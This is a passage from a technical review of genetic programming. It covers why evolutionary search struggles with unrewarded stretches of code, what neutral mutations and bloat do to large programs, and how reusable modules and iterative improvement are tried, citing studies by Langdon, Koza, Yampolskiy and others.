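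A rough calculation suggests that the length of a program matters much less than the longest stretch of it that the search must get right before the score improves. Suppose a task needs one particular program of 50 instructions, each chosen from 100, and the score improves each time the search completes another group of *g* correct instructions. Each group takes about 100^*g* attempts, and there are 50/*g* groups. The search therefore takes about 5,000 attempts with groups of one, 250,000 with groups of two (within PushGP's usual budget), and 10^11 with groups of five. If only the complete program improves the score, the search takes about 10^100 attempts. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks have many solutions and real searches lose parts they have already found.

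Such stretches occur even in tiny programs. In the Santa Fe trail, a long-standing GP benchmark, a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of 89 food pellets, and its score is the number of pellets eaten. Langdon reports a systematic study of 889 million programs for this task. The shortest solutions have 11 nodes, and changing any one node lowers the score to at most 36, and usually below 24. Programs with middling scores often have no better neighbour. Selection gave GP no advantage over random sampling on this task. Ordinary GP needed about 450,000 programs to solve it by the usual estimate, while random sampling of programs of length 18 needed about 400,000.

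Selection can also lead the search away from the solution. In the MAX problem, the aim is to build the tree with the largest possible value from addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5, within a depth limit. At first, addition is better, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, so selection removes multiplication from the population. But the best trees need multiplication near the root, where the branches are worth more than 2, and runs that have lost it there often fail. According to Langdon, GP is still exponentially better than random search on MAX, so a misleading start does not always prevent success.

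### Is software too discontinuous to evolve?

After reviewing the best-known results in evolutionary computing, Yampolskiy (2018) concluded in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He defines non-trivial software as a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. In one of his examples, a system called AI Programmer took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and more than six million to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". He challenged the field to produce a counterexample.

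The benchmark record supports him on the facts, at least for GP that relies on random variation. He argues that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, and that evolutionary search, as a form of hill climbing, fails where fitness is not continuous. Programs are discrete, since there is nothing halfway between a plus and a minus sign, but evolution can succeed on discrete problems. The score for Smallest jumps from 25% to 50% to 75%, and PushGP still solves it in nearly every run. Stimpson's lists of numbers are discrete too, and evolution found one correct list among 10^33.

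The search can fail in a small space too. In another of Stimpson's experiments, a program was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 6, so there were only 49 programs, few enough to check by hand in a few minutes. The score depended on the average of the two numbers, rounded down, and on the difference between them. The pairs (2, 5) and (5, 2) had the top score of 8, and (3, 4) scored 6. To get from (3, 4) to (2, 5), both numbers have to change. Changing only the first lowers the score to 5, and changing only the second lowers it to 2. Each mutation could change only one number, and about a third of the time the search never found the answer. Stimpson left one run going for 100 million generations, and its best score stayed at 6.

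A continuous score doesn't guarantee success either. Stimpson also tried one shaped like a sharp diagonal ridge, where changing either of two numbers alone lowered the score. More than 1% of all possible programs met the target, but the search occasionally took half a million generations to find one. When Stimpson replaced the ridge with a smooth hill, stretched and tilted in the same way, the search could make progress by changing one number at a time.

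Yampolskiy is right that evolution needs some sort of slope to climb, but the test for one is whether a change that the search can make in one step will raise the score, not continuity. Ordinary software often offers no such change, because several parts have to be right before any of them affects the output. Whether one exists depends on the task, the language and the scoring together, and X-Word Lines shows that better scoring can make a difference.

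Yampolskiy also blames a shortage of computing power. He quotes an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that simulating the nervous systems from a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers at the time managed about 10^17. But the estimate is for evolving human-level intelligence, so it has little bearing on a program that a person could write in an hour. More computing power would also do little about unrewarded stretches. With 100 instructions to choose from, each additional instruction the search has to guess multiplies the work by 100, so a computer a million times faster could cross a stretch only three instructions longer.

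He is reluctant to accept that there might be no path of gradual improvements to a working program, because he thinks it would count against the accepted account of how species arose. This doesn't follow, because natural selection had no particular organism to produce. Anything that survived and reproduced would do, whereas a GP run on Checksum has to find one function somebody chose in advance.

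### Rewarding what happens inside a program

If a program's final output gives the search too little information, an obvious remedy is to also score some of what the program does before producing it. This has been tried since the field began. Sobania and colleagues note that Cramer's 1985 paper took into account whether a program had changed its initial values and whether it contained working loops. They don't think such simple checks are enough, and recommend that researchers find ways to reward correctly solved sub-problems. The user could write tests for each sub-problem, but would then have to know how to divide up the task. The methods below try to get more guidance from the original examples instead.

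*Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (Vistrup, 2022) gives every expression in a program its own score. When the program runs, the system records which expressions could have affected each piece of the output. It scores each piece against the correct answer, and an expression's score is the average for the pieces it could have affected. If a program prints "Hello Gorld" instead of "Hello World", the G mainly lowers the score of the expression that produced it. The system then mutates one expression at a time, choosing low-scoring ones more often, and keeps the change only if the new expression scores better than the one it replaced.

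Local scores also make it possible to evolve a condition in stages. Take a function that should return the smaller of two numbers, *n* and *m*. It is easy to find a program that always returns *n*, which is right about half the time. The full solution, "if *n* ≤ *m* then *n*, else *m*", requires a condition and a second branch at once. Vistrup adds a temporary kind of expression, "suppose", that holds a condition without acting on it:

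1. The program returns *n*, with "suppose true" attached.
2. Mutation changes the condition to *n* ≤ *m*. The output stays the same, but the condition now scores better, because it is true when *n* is the right answer and false when it isn't.
3. The system turns "suppose" into a real "if", with *n* in both branches.
4. Mutation changes the second branch to *m*.

The search can now make one large change as a series of small steps, each of which either improves the program's fitness or leaves it unchanged. To keep programs from filling up with unused structure, the system repeatedly adds a few redundant expressions, tries 300 mutations, removes the additions that turned out to be useless and then simplifies what is left.

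In five runs on each problem, the system always found a correct program for summing a list, choosing the smaller of two numbers and inserting a number into a sorted list, but never for sorting or reversing a list. On even parity, it needed about 882 programs for a 99% chance of success. Koza's GP with automatically defined functions, which lets a program evolve its own subroutines, needed 1,440,000.

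That comparison overstates what local scoring achieved. Vistrup's table also includes exhaustive enumeration, which tries programs one after another and needed 9,478. It did better than all six other GP systems in the table, so much of the difference must come from the choice of language. Vistrup's system also has help with recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller input. When an unfinished function calls itself, the system supplies the correct answer from its training data instead of running the faulty code. This keeps one mistake from spreading through every later call, but it requires correct answers for the smaller inputs too.

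In its failed attempt to reverse lists, the system wrote one rule for empty lists, another for lists of one item, another for lists of two, and so on. Each rule raised the score, but none brought the program closer to a general method. Local scoring would probably not help much with Checksum either, because its answer is a single character at the end of a chain of operations. An expression that correctly adds up the codes affects only that character, so if a later step is wrong, the score doesn't distinguish the correct sum from the mistake.

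Krzysztof Krawiec's behavioural program synthesis addresses this case more directly. The system records the value that every part of a program produces on every training case, in a table with one row per case and one column per part. It then trains a standard machine-learning model, usually a decision tree (a set of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer), to predict the correct outputs from the columns. If a small tree predicts them well, the program must already have computed something useful, even if the rest of the program uses it badly. The system gives the program a better fitness and can save the useful parts in an archive for later mutations to insert elsewhere. Krawiec and colleagues reported higher success rates than ordinary GP, mostly on small problems in logic and algebra.

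On Checksum, such a system could plausibly reward a program for reaching the remainder after division by 64, because each remainder corresponds to exactly one character. The sum itself also determines the character, but it would be harder to recognise. Sums that differ by 64 give the same character and neighbouring sums give different ones, so a decision tree would need a great many branches to use the sum. The search would still have to cross a stretch without reward, though a shorter one.

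A third approach is to learn the score. *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming (2019)* describes NetSyn, which evolves short list-processing programs of a fixed length and uses a neural network to estimate how promising each one is. It also periodically checks the close neighbours of the highest-scoring programs for a solution. The network only guides the search, and NetSyn still uses the input-output examples to check whether a program is correct. The network's usefulness depends on whether it has learned to recognise progress on the kind of task being solved.

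Geometric semantic GP, which Alberto Moraglio, Krawiec and Colin Johnson introduced in 2012, changes how the system produces new programs but not how it scores them. It treats a program's outputs on the training cases as a point in space, with one dimension per case. The correct outputs are another point, and the error is the distance between the two. Crossover of two numerical programs P and Q produces the child *r*P + (1 − *r*)Q, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. On every case the child's output lies between those of its parents, so the child can't be further from the target than the worse parent. Mutation adds a small multiple of the difference between two random programs, which moves the point a short way in a random direction. From any wrong point, some small move leads closer to the target, so the search doesn't get stuck on local peaks. The method outperformed ordinary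 GP in the original experiments, which used logical functions, polynomials and simple classification rules.

It also produces enormous programs, because each child of a crossover contains both of its parents in full. If size doubles every generation, a ten-node program grows to more than ten billion nodes in 30 generations. Later implementations avoid writing out the whole program by storing references to the parents and reusing their recorded outputs. The programs are long, but each is a weighted mixture of random fragments that together come close to the right outputs, and no fragment needs to do a recognisable part of the job. This can work well for a smooth numerical function, but it is a poor way to find a rule like Checksum's, where a change of 1 in the sum can move the answer from one end of its range to the other.

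## What mutation and crossover do to a large program

Selection can act on a random change only if the changed program still runs and behaves differently on at least one test. Many changes to a large program either stop it from running or have no effect on the test results.

### Changes that break the program

Both failures occur in grammatical evolution, the form of grammar-guided GP that uses a list of numbers to pick grammar rules. For Smallest, Sobania and colleagues use a list that begins 12, 25, 30, 42.

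If a mutation changes the 12 to 13, the remainder after division by five becomes 3, which selects an "if" statement instead of an assignment. An "if" needs a condition, so the system reads the 25, which used to select the variable `int5`, as a choice of condition and gets "True". The 30 and the 42, which used to select two nested calls to `min`, now select kinds of statement. The rest of the list produces two pointless assignments and the start of a third, then ends with four gaps unfilled, so the previously correct program is now invalid.

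Changing the 12 to 17 would do nothing, because the remainder is still 2. Mutations that replace one randomly chosen number in this list with a random value leave the Python code unchanged about a quarter of the time. A longer unused tail would raise that share. *Evo\* 2022* (2022), a volume of short conference papers, reports a share of 90% for grammatical evolution in general, and adds that initial populations are often 70% invalid. Sobania and colleagues also describe an experiment that applied successive one-number mutations to a correct program. After only a few steps, a high percentage of the results were invalid.

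Storing the tree of grammar choices avoids the knock-on effect, because replacing one branch doesn't alter how the system reads the others. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023) uses trees but warns that nobody can predict in general which form will give better results.

Ordinary source code breaks easily too. *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (Petke, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) reports the effects of random edits to ten Java programs of up to 500,000 lines. Each edit copied, deleted, replaced or swapped lines or statements in frequently used parts of the code. Between 12% and 34% of single-statement edits left a program that passed all its tests, compared with 2% to 6% of sequences of five edits. Each additional statement edit cut the share of programs that compiled by about a quarter, and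 each additional line edit by about half. At that rate, a program with five random line edits is a sixteenth as likely to compile as a program with one.

The results for five edits are bad, but better than they would be if each edit failed independently. In that case, a pass rate of 34% per edit would fall to less than half a percent after five. Some stretches of code probably tolerate almost any edit, perhaps because the tests barely check them.

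A common reason mutants fail to compile is that a copied statement uses a variable that doesn't exist in its new place. In *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter*, Langdon (2025) tried to repair such mutants automatically. The C++ compiler often suggests a similar name for an unknown variable, so Langdon's system substituted the suggestion and compiled again. This repaired only one of many thousands of mutants, and that mutant wasn't useful.

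### Changes that disappear

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, attributes the silent changes to information lost during computation. Suppose one step of a program adds two numbers. It produces 8 from 3 and 5, and also from 2 and 6. The next step receives only the 8, so its result can't depend on which pair was added. If a mutation earlier in the program changed 3 and 5 to 2 and 6, no later step could recover the difference. Any step can lose information that later steps can't restore. Adding two 32-bit numbers, for example, takes in up to 64 bits of information and produces at most 32.

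If only one of the two numbers in an addition is wrong, the sum is wrong too: changing 4 + 4 to 4 + 5 changes the result from 8 to 9. Other operations often absorb such errors. Suppose a mutation replaces *a* with *a* + 1 in the program `min(min(a, b), min(c, d))`. With four different integers in random order, the inner `min` discards the change half the time, when *b* is smaller than *a*. The outer `min` discards it in half of the remaining cases, so the output changes on a quarter of the inputs. In a ten-level tree of this kind, which finds the smallest of 1,024 numbers, the output would change on one input in 1,024.

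Langdon measured the effect in programs evolved to compute the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The programs could use the numbers 0 to 3, the position in the sequence, addition, subtraction, multiplication, and a function called SRF, which looks up the program's own answer for an earlier position. SRF returns a default value if the requested position is invalid. Langdon ran GP ten times for 1,000 generations, with no limit on program size, and took one tree from each run. Five of the ten trees were right on all 20 training cases.

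The trees had 487,186 nodes in total. At every node, on each of the 20 cases, Langdon replaced the value with a random integer and let the rest of the calculation continue. Of these 9,743,720 errors, 99.7% had no effect on the output. Langdon also tried the smallest possible error, adding 1 to the value, with very similar results. Five of the ten trees show how little the number of sensitive nodes depends on size:

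| Nodes in the tree | Depth | Share of nodes where adding 1 changed any output | Approximate number of such nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | 33 | 7.5% | 58 |
| 4,347 | 160 | 1.4% | 63 |
| 23,289 | 220 | 3.0% | 700 |
| 53,305 | 485 | 0.03% | 17 |
| 131,159 | 449 | 0.13% | 170 |

The tree with 53,305 nodes had fewer sensitive nodes than the one with 771. In most trees, nearly all the sensitive nodes lay within eight levels of the root, where the output emerges. The share of errors that survived fell exponentially as they travelled up the tree, by 18% to 28% per level, so 14 to 23 levels reduced it a hundredfold.

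Large and small errors behaved alike because they stopped at points where the size of the error made no difference. Langdon looked at the added-1 errors that ended at the same node on all 20 cases. A fifth of them ended at a multiplication by zero, which gives zero however wrong the other number is. The rest ended at an SRF function, nearly always because it returned the same default value as it had without the error. The function returns that default whether a position is slightly or far out of range.

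These trees had evolved for far longer than most GP programs, and without a size limit, so 99.7% is probably high for GP in general. But the effect doesn't require long evolution. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022), Langdon generated random polynomials with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep inside them seldom affected any of 1,501 tests, because rounding in 32-bit arithmetic gradually removed the difference.

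### Silent changes in human-written software

A neutral change is one that alters none of a program's test results. In *Software mutational robustness* (2013), Schulte, Fry and colleagues use that name for the share of random changes that are neutral, and measure it in 22 C programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the text-search tool grep. Their mutations copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. On average, 36.8% of the mutants compiled and passed every test, and no program scored below 21.2%.

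Weak tests could produce the same result, since a mutation in code that no test runs looks neutral. Schulte and colleagues therefore mutated only code that the tests ran, and counted mutants with identical compiled code only once. They also compared programs with very different tests. In four sorting programs, whose tests covered every statement, an average of 26.7% of mutants were neutral. The average was 29.8% in four programs from a collection built for testing research, most of which had thousands of tests each. It was 43.7% in the 14 production programs, but their tests covered only 38% of the code on average. Poor tests may well explain part of that higher figure, so the sorting programs are the safer guide.

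Schulte and colleagues then examined 35 neutral mutants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of the printed numbers, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did redundant work. This is good evidence that neutral changes can be harmless, though sorting is unusually easy to test thoroughly. Langdon (2024) reports that C and C++ programs also tolerate many changes to their source code, and that deeply nested code tends to tolerate more.

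Whether software is fragile or robust depends on what a change affects. A copied statement with an undeclared variable stops the whole program from compiling, however unimportant the statement is. A wrong value deep in a calculation may pass through dozens of operations, any of which can mask the error, but one step from the output it will probably show. Evolved trees hundreds of levels deep are therefore much less sensitive to changes than a short sorting program.

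The representation determines which of these changes are common. In grammatical evolution, changing a number near the front of the list can change the meaning of everything after it. In a tree where any branch fits anywhere, every child runs, but most random crossover points are near the leaves, far from the output. Push programs also still run when instructions are misplaced. Preventing crashes makes it possible to score every child, but it doesn't guarantee that the child will do anything new.

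### How bloat protects a program from change

Neutral code also helps to explain bloat, the growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved logic programs with six inputs, two of which specify which of the other four the program should output. He tested every program on all 64 possible combinations of input values. The population had 500 programs, and crossover was the only source of change. Most runs found a perfect program early and then continued for thousands of generations.

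At generation 400 of a typical run, one perfect program had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. Much of the rest lay inside branches that give the same value for every input. Such branches evolve easily. For example, combining an input with its opposite under AND always gives 0. If that 0 feeds into another AND, the result is also 0, whatever the other branch computes.

Useless code makes crossover less likely to damage a program's children. If crossover picks a point at random in the 15,495-instruction program, it hits one of the 111 useful instructions about 0.7% of the time. In a 1,000-instruction program with the same 111 useful instructions, it would hit one 11% of the time. The shorter program would have more damaged children, and selection would remove them. Langdon's data fit this explanation, which goes back to Andrew Singleton. In a typical run, 90% of the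 damaged children had inherited their root from a parent that was smaller than average.

Over 500 generations of that run, crossover changed 99.6% of children only in code below a constant, and fewer than two of these children per generation lost any fitness. It changed code elsewhere in only about two children per generation, but on average 0.8 of these children per generation lost fitness. A change there was therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to reduce fitness.

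This kind of growth can happen without crossover. Schulte and colleagues randomly mutated a working sorting program, keeping only the mutants that passed all the tests. Over 250 rounds, the programs became longer and a growing share of further mutations were neutral. When the researchers also rejected any mutant longer than the original program, that share still rose, but by less. Selecting only for passing tests can therefore favour programs that are hard to change.

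Bloat eventually stops. Once programs are so large that crossover hits useful code less than about once per generation, longer parents no longer have an advantage and the average size drifts up and down. Langdon estimates that this happens when program size reaches roughly the population size multiplied by the amount of useful code, which was 248,500 instructions in these experiments. That limit is far too high to be useful in practice, so experimenters still need to set their own size limits, and many also simplify the finished program.

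### Gentler mutations

Subtree mutation can replace a large block of code at once. Some newer methods try to make random changes less destructive. One such method, uniform mutation by addition and deletion (UMAD), is an operator for PushGP. It adds new instructions at random places, then deletes instructions at random, so new code can appear without replacing any particular piece of old code. This suits a task like Smallest, where one added instruction can raise the score.

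According to Sobania and colleagues, UMAD notably improved success rates on several of the 29 exercises and became the usual mutation operator in PushGP. Researchers also changed how PushGP selects parents, so the overall progress since 2015 is not a measure of UMAD's benefit.

In linear GP, a small mutation can make an instruction read a different register, which disconnects it from the value it needs. Alexander Lalejini and Charles Ofria addressed this with tag-based memory, in which each memory cell has a binary label and an instruction uses the cell whose label differs from its own in the fewest places. If two cells are labelled 000000 and 111111, an instruction labelled 000001 uses the first cell, and it still does so if a mutation changes its label to 000011. Sobania and colleagues credit Lalejini and Ofria's system with solutions to five of the exercises: Number IO, For Loop Index,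 Grade, Median and Smallest. These solutions came from the whole system, so they don't show how much the memory scheme contributed.

Structured grammatical evolution keeps a separate list of choices for each non-terminal (a gap that the grammar's rules fill), so a change in one list has less effect on how the system interprets the rest. *Context Matters* (2023) gives each grammar rule its own mutation rate, which adapts during the run. Combined with a reorganised grammar, this method performed as well as or significantly better than standard mutation on three benchmarks.

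These methods mainly reduce breakage. They do less to reduce silent changes, and tag-based memory creates more of them by design, because many mutations of a label leave the instruction pointing at the same cell.

### Lost guidance and hidden faults

A change that leaves the score the same can still be useful. Half of the additions on the route to Smallest described earlier were like this, but they put a number in place for the next instruction to use. Schulte and colleagues, drawing on biology, similarly argue that neutral changes let a population spread out and reach programs it couldn't reach directly. This works only if a later change can bring the new code into use. In a short Push program, one more instruction may be enough, but if the new code is below a constant in a huge tree, it has no effect until something removes the constant.

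As long as a change doesn't affect the program's output, the child has exactly the same error as its parent on every training case, so lexicase selection can't separate them any better than a summed score can. Selection therefore can't favour a correct step towards the solution over a harmful one if both are deep in the program. Langdon estimates that, with more than about five to seven levels of nesting, most individual changes have no visible effect. Langdon (2022), in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, suggests that this may be why evolution stagnates. One practical benefit is that a computer can skip calculations that a change hasn't affected, which reduced the number of operations in the Fibonacci runs by a factor of 27 to 41.

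Silent changes also make tests less reliable. In Langdon's logic experiment, the tests covered all 64 possible inputs, so a change that passed them was harmless. The Fibonacci tests covered only the first 20 positions of an infinite sequence, so an SRF function that returns its default value on all 20 could hide a fault that appears at position 21. Selection can't remove such a fault, and further crossover can spread it through the population. Even when a test input produces a wrong internal value, the error may disappear before it reaches the output, and the program still passes.

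Langdon objects to concentrating changes near the root, where they have an effect, because this would leave most of the program's code, below a thin top layer, unable to adapt. Langdon instead proposes building large systems from many shallow programs, each close to the tests that score it, and points out that software companies already prefer testing small modules to testing only the complete system. As with rewards for sub-problems, somebody would have to supply the tests for each part.

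## Building programs from reusable parts

Programmers usually divide large software into functions and classes, write each one once, and use it wherever they need it. Since the early 1990s, GP researchers have tried to evolve programs that are built the same way. This has worked well on some problems with a lot of repetition. But Saini and Spector (2019), in *Using Modularity Metrics as Design Features to Guide Evolution in Genetic Programming*, noted that nobody had yet evolved large software from reusable modules. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) still describes modularity as difficult to evolve consistently, and adds that most leading methods don't explicitly promote it.

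### Subroutines that evolve with the main program

Koza called his version automatically defined functions. Each program in the population has several branches. One is the main program, which produces the output, and the others define subroutines that it can call. The user chooses the number of subroutines and how many inputs each takes. Evolution determines what they compute and whether the main program uses them. Crossover swaps code only between matching branches, so a piece of the main program can't end up in a subroutine, where its variables would have no meaning.

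In *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (1994), Koza tested genetic programming on even parity, where a program must return true if an even number of its inputs are true. The only operations were AND, OR and their negations, NAND and NOR. The training cases covered every combination of inputs, so any program with a perfect score was correct.

Koza measured effort as the number of programs GP has to process for a 99% chance of success. For example, 35% of the four-input runs without subroutines had succeeded by generation 28. Eleven such runs are enough, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.65^11, or about 0.9%. A run processes 4,000 programs in each of 29 generations, counting the initial one, so the effort is 4,000 × 29 × 11 = 1,276,000 programs.

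| Inputs | Effort without subroutines | Effort with subroutines | Nodes in one solution, without | Nodes in one solution, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80,000 | – | 45 | – |
| 4 | 1,276,000 | 88,000 | 149 | 45 |
| 5 | no solution in 20 runs | 144,000 | 347 (from a larger population) | 160 |
| 6 | – | 864,000 | – | – |
| 7 | – | 1,440,000 | – | – |
| 11 | – | solved, effort not measured | – | 220 |

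One of the four-input solutions shows where the saving came from. Its first subroutine computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, as `NOR(NOR(a, b), AND(a, b))`. Its second subroutine used the first to compute the opposite. With the surplus code removed, the whole program was equivalent to this:

`XOR(NOT XOR(D1, D0), XOR(D3, D2))`

The search had to discover XOR only once, although the program needs it three times.

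Parity is close to an ideal case for subroutines, because the same small function solves most of the problem. Poli, Page and Langdon point out in *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes* that Koza made the task harder by leaving XOR and its opposite out of the building blocks, and that his subroutines regularly recreated them. Their system had all 16 two-input logical functions as building blocks. It solved the six-input problem with an effort of 17,000, compared with 1,344,000 in Koza's experiments with subroutines. It also used gentler forms of mutation and crossover, so the building blocks don't explain the whole difference.

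Increasing the population from 4,000 to 16,000 also reduced the effort for the four-input problem without subroutines to 384,000, only about four times the effort with them.

Other kinds of module have had mixed results. In *Tag-based modularity in tree-based genetic programming* (2012), tags like those in Spector's calculator helped substantially on a lawnmower-steering task, but not on four-input parity.

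A recent descendant of Koza's method fits formulas to data. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) represents each formula as a row of small trees. A tree can call any tree before it in the row, which rules out endless loops, and the last tree gives the answer. The formula can therefore be much larger than any of its trees. One test formula adds up eight copies of the same expression, sin(*x*ᵢ + *x*₀), with a different *x*ᵢ in each. On artificial data from formulas like this, the modular version found the true formula faster than the single-tree version. It was also generally more accurate across the datasets, which included five real ones. However, success with formulas is only indirect evidence about software.

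### Making modules safe to change

A mistake in a shared subroutine does more harm. In the XOR subroutine above, changing AND to NOR turns XOR into OR. If this affected only one of the three uses in the simplified program, the program would be right on 12 of the 16 cases. Because all three uses share the definition, it is right on only nine, one more than a program that always returns true. A mutation that repairs the subroutine also repairs every use at once, but in a program that already works fairly well, most random changes do harm.

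A new module adds nothing to a program's fitness until another part of the program calls it with suitable inputs and uses the result correctly. Until then, selection does not protect it, just as it does not protect a half-finished solution to the Checksum problem.

Modules have therefore helped less than their importance in human programming would suggest. Saini (2022) writes in *Labeled Modules in Programs That Evolve* that the ability to evolve modules has not improved the performance of most GP systems. Saini suggests this may be partly because adding or deleting a module often changes a program's performance far more than adding or deleting a single instruction.

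Saini's remedy for PushGP is GLEAM, a system in which each program carries its own small library of labelled modules. Extraction takes a stretch of code from the program and stores it in the library under an unused label. Absorption does the opposite, replacing a label in the program with the code it stands for. An extracted module contains code the program was already running, so it doesn't have to begin as a random fragment that nothing calls yet. Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack introduced similar operations, compression and expansion, in the 1990s.

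Push modules have another weakness because they share stacks with the code that calls them. Suppose the integer stack holds 5, 8 and 3, with 3 on top, and a module should replace the top two numbers with the smaller one. It runs INTEGER.MIN once and leaves 5 and 3. If a mutation adds a second INTEGER.MIN, the module still leaves the correct answer, 3, on top, but it also removes the 5, which the rest of the program may have stored for later.

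Saini, Spector and Helmuth (2022), in *Environments with Local Scopes for Modules in Genetic Programming*, ran each module in a separate scope, so that it could work with its own values without changing the caller's. Each module returns a single value. Success rates rose on several program synthesis problems. A scope limits the damage a faulty module can do, but the module can still return a wrong answer to every part of the program that calls it.

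In most systems, the links between modules also stay fixed while a program runs. This is awkward for a program like Spector's calculator, where what a key does must depend on what came before. *Tag-based regulation of modules in genetic programming improves context-dependent problem solving* (2020) describes an extension that lets a program's instructions regulate its modules during a run, much as genes in a cell regulate one another.

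### Ready-made patterns, types and archives

Functional programming also allows code reuse through higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs. One example, "fold", works through a list and combines each item with the result so far. To compute even parity, a program can start with "true" and fold the list with XOR. The search then only has to find XOR, because fold already contains the loop. The resulting program works for a list of any length, unlike Koza's 220-node solution, which handles exactly 11 inputs. Poli and colleagues credit Tina Yu with evolving general parity programs of this kind, using recursion and small unnamed functions that evolve inside the main program.

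Much of the saving comes from a person's decision to include fold in the language. Fold suits the many tasks that process a list one item at a time, but it wouldn't help with a program that is difficult for other reasons.

Types can also reduce the search. If every function has declared input and output types, the system can skip combinations that make no sense, such as taking the square root of a text string. Suppose a language has 100 functions but only eight fit at each point in a chain of four. The number of possible chains falls from 100 million to 4,096. Types don't help the system choose among the remaining chains, though, and a chain with the right types can still compute the wrong thing.

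Strict types can limit reuse, because a function that reverses a list of numbers can't reverse a list of words. *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020) avoids this by using polymorphic types, which let one function work on lists of anything. The system can also call functions from existing software and print its results as readable source code. It performed about as well as PushGP and a grammar-guided system, so its main advantage was that evolved code could use human-written code and fit into it.

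Some evidence from outside GP suggests that reuse itself matters. *Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse* (Diaconu, 2020) presents a non-evolutionary search that invents helper functions while building a program. In experiments, reusing these functions was important for a variety of problems and perhaps essential for some.

A system can also carry useful code from one problem to the next. *Knowledge-Driven Program Synthesis via Adaptive Replacement Mutation and Auto-constructed Subprogram Archives* (2022) automatically builds archives of subprograms that mutation can insert into programs for later problems. An archive could shorten the long stretches without reward that make some tasks hard. If an earlier task had required the sum of a text's character codes, the search for Checksum could insert that step whole. The search would still have to find the remaining steps,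 and the archive would help only if somebody had set a suitable task beforehand. The archived code may also contain surplus instructions or faults that the earlier tests missed.

### Improving one program repeatedly

Yuan and Banzhaf (2022), in *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, divide the search instead of the program. They were inspired by the way programmers write a simple first version and then keep improving it. Their method works on one current program at a time:

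1. It generates random programs and makes the best one the current program.
2. It searches for a patch, a short sequence of edits, that improves the current program. Each edit replaces, inserts or deletes part of the program's tree.
3. If it finds one, the improved program becomes the current program, and step 2 begins again.
4. If no patch helps, it replaces a larger branch with the best of several random ones and improves the result as before. It then continues from the better of the old and new programs.

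A program counts as better if it has a higher score, or the same score and fewer nodes. This rule constantly discourages bloat.

In one version, the search starts with a set of empty patches. The system copies each one several times, adds a random edit to every copy, and uses tournaments to choose which patches to extend next. A patch can stay in the set even if it produces a worse program than the current one. The search can therefore find two or three changes that improve the program only in combination, but patches have a maximum length, so it can't find improvements this way if they need a long series of edits before any benefit appears. A second version evolves a population of patches by mutation and crossover.

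Yuan and Banzhaf created test problems by generating 200 random list-processing programs and recording 100 input-output examples from each. The language included functions such as sorting a list, adding it up and keeping only its even numbers. Each program had 10 to 15 nodes, while an earlier study with a similar language had used programs of at most seven. Yuan and Banzhaf also used 185 text-processing tasks from a program synthesis competition. Every method had one run of up to an hour per task.

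| Method | List tasks solved (of 200) | Text tasks solved (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative improvement, extending patches | 141 | 172 |
| Iterative improvement, evolving patches | 136 | 172 |
| Hill climbing with restarts | 80 | 156 |
| Standard GP | 65 | 159 |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 158 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 24 | 108 |

The advantage on list tasks is too large to be luck, although a single run per task is a noisy measure. Yuan and Banzhaf also ran each method 50 times on ten hard list tasks. The first version of their method succeeded in 245 of the 500 runs, and standard GP succeeded in 28. They picked the ten tasks at random from those that at most three methods had solved, which favours the methods that had solved the most tasks.

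Standard GP was also a fairly weak baseline. It used tournament selection on a total score, and the comparison did not include PushGP or lexicase selection. Hill climbing used the same kinds of edit as the new method and solved 15 more list tasks than GP, so some of the new method's advantage over GP probably comes from the edits.

The gap was much smaller on the text tasks. Their scoring gave partial credit for output that resembled the correct text, whereas each list example was either right or wrong. Partial credit may have helped the other methods keep up, or the text tasks may have been easier.

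The improvement is impressive for programs of this size, and most solutions to the list tasks also worked on new examples. But the target programs had at most 15 nodes, and a single node could sort a whole list. The experiment therefore can't show whether repeated improvement would produce a component with several routines that share state. There might be few changes to a half-built component that count as improvements.

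### Letting people write tests for the parts

The most direct way to reward a correct module is to test it separately. In test-driven decomposition, a person divides the task into modules and writes tests for each, and GP evolves the modules one at a time. Each module has its own score, even if no other code calls it yet.

Evolving a program's parts separately can take far fewer runs than evolving them together. Suppose a program needs five routines, and a run has a 20% chance of finding any given one. Evolving them separately takes about five runs each, or 25 in total. If a single run had to find all five, and the chances were independent, it would succeed about once in 3,125 runs.

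The drawback is that somebody has to design the program first. For Checksum, a person could write tests for a routine that adds up character codes, such as checking that "ProgSys" gives 727. But anyone who can write that test already knows how the calculation begins, and could write the routine in a line or two.

The seat-booking component described earlier would require the person to make more decisions. Before writing a test for the routine that releases a seat, they have to choose how the shared record represents taken seats, what information the routine receives, and what should happen if the seat was already free. A test might then start with seats 4 and 7 taken, release seat 4, and check that only seat 7 is still taken. Such a test is easier to use than a long sequence of calls because it sets up the record directly. It also reduces GP's task to writing a short function like those in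 the benchmarks, since the person has already designed the interface, the state and how the work is divided among routines.

Sketching, a technique from outside GP, involves a similar trade-off. As Sobania and colleagues describe it, the programmer writes an unfinished program, including its loops and conditions, and the computer fills in the gaps. The programmer must also supply a reference implementation or tests to check the result.

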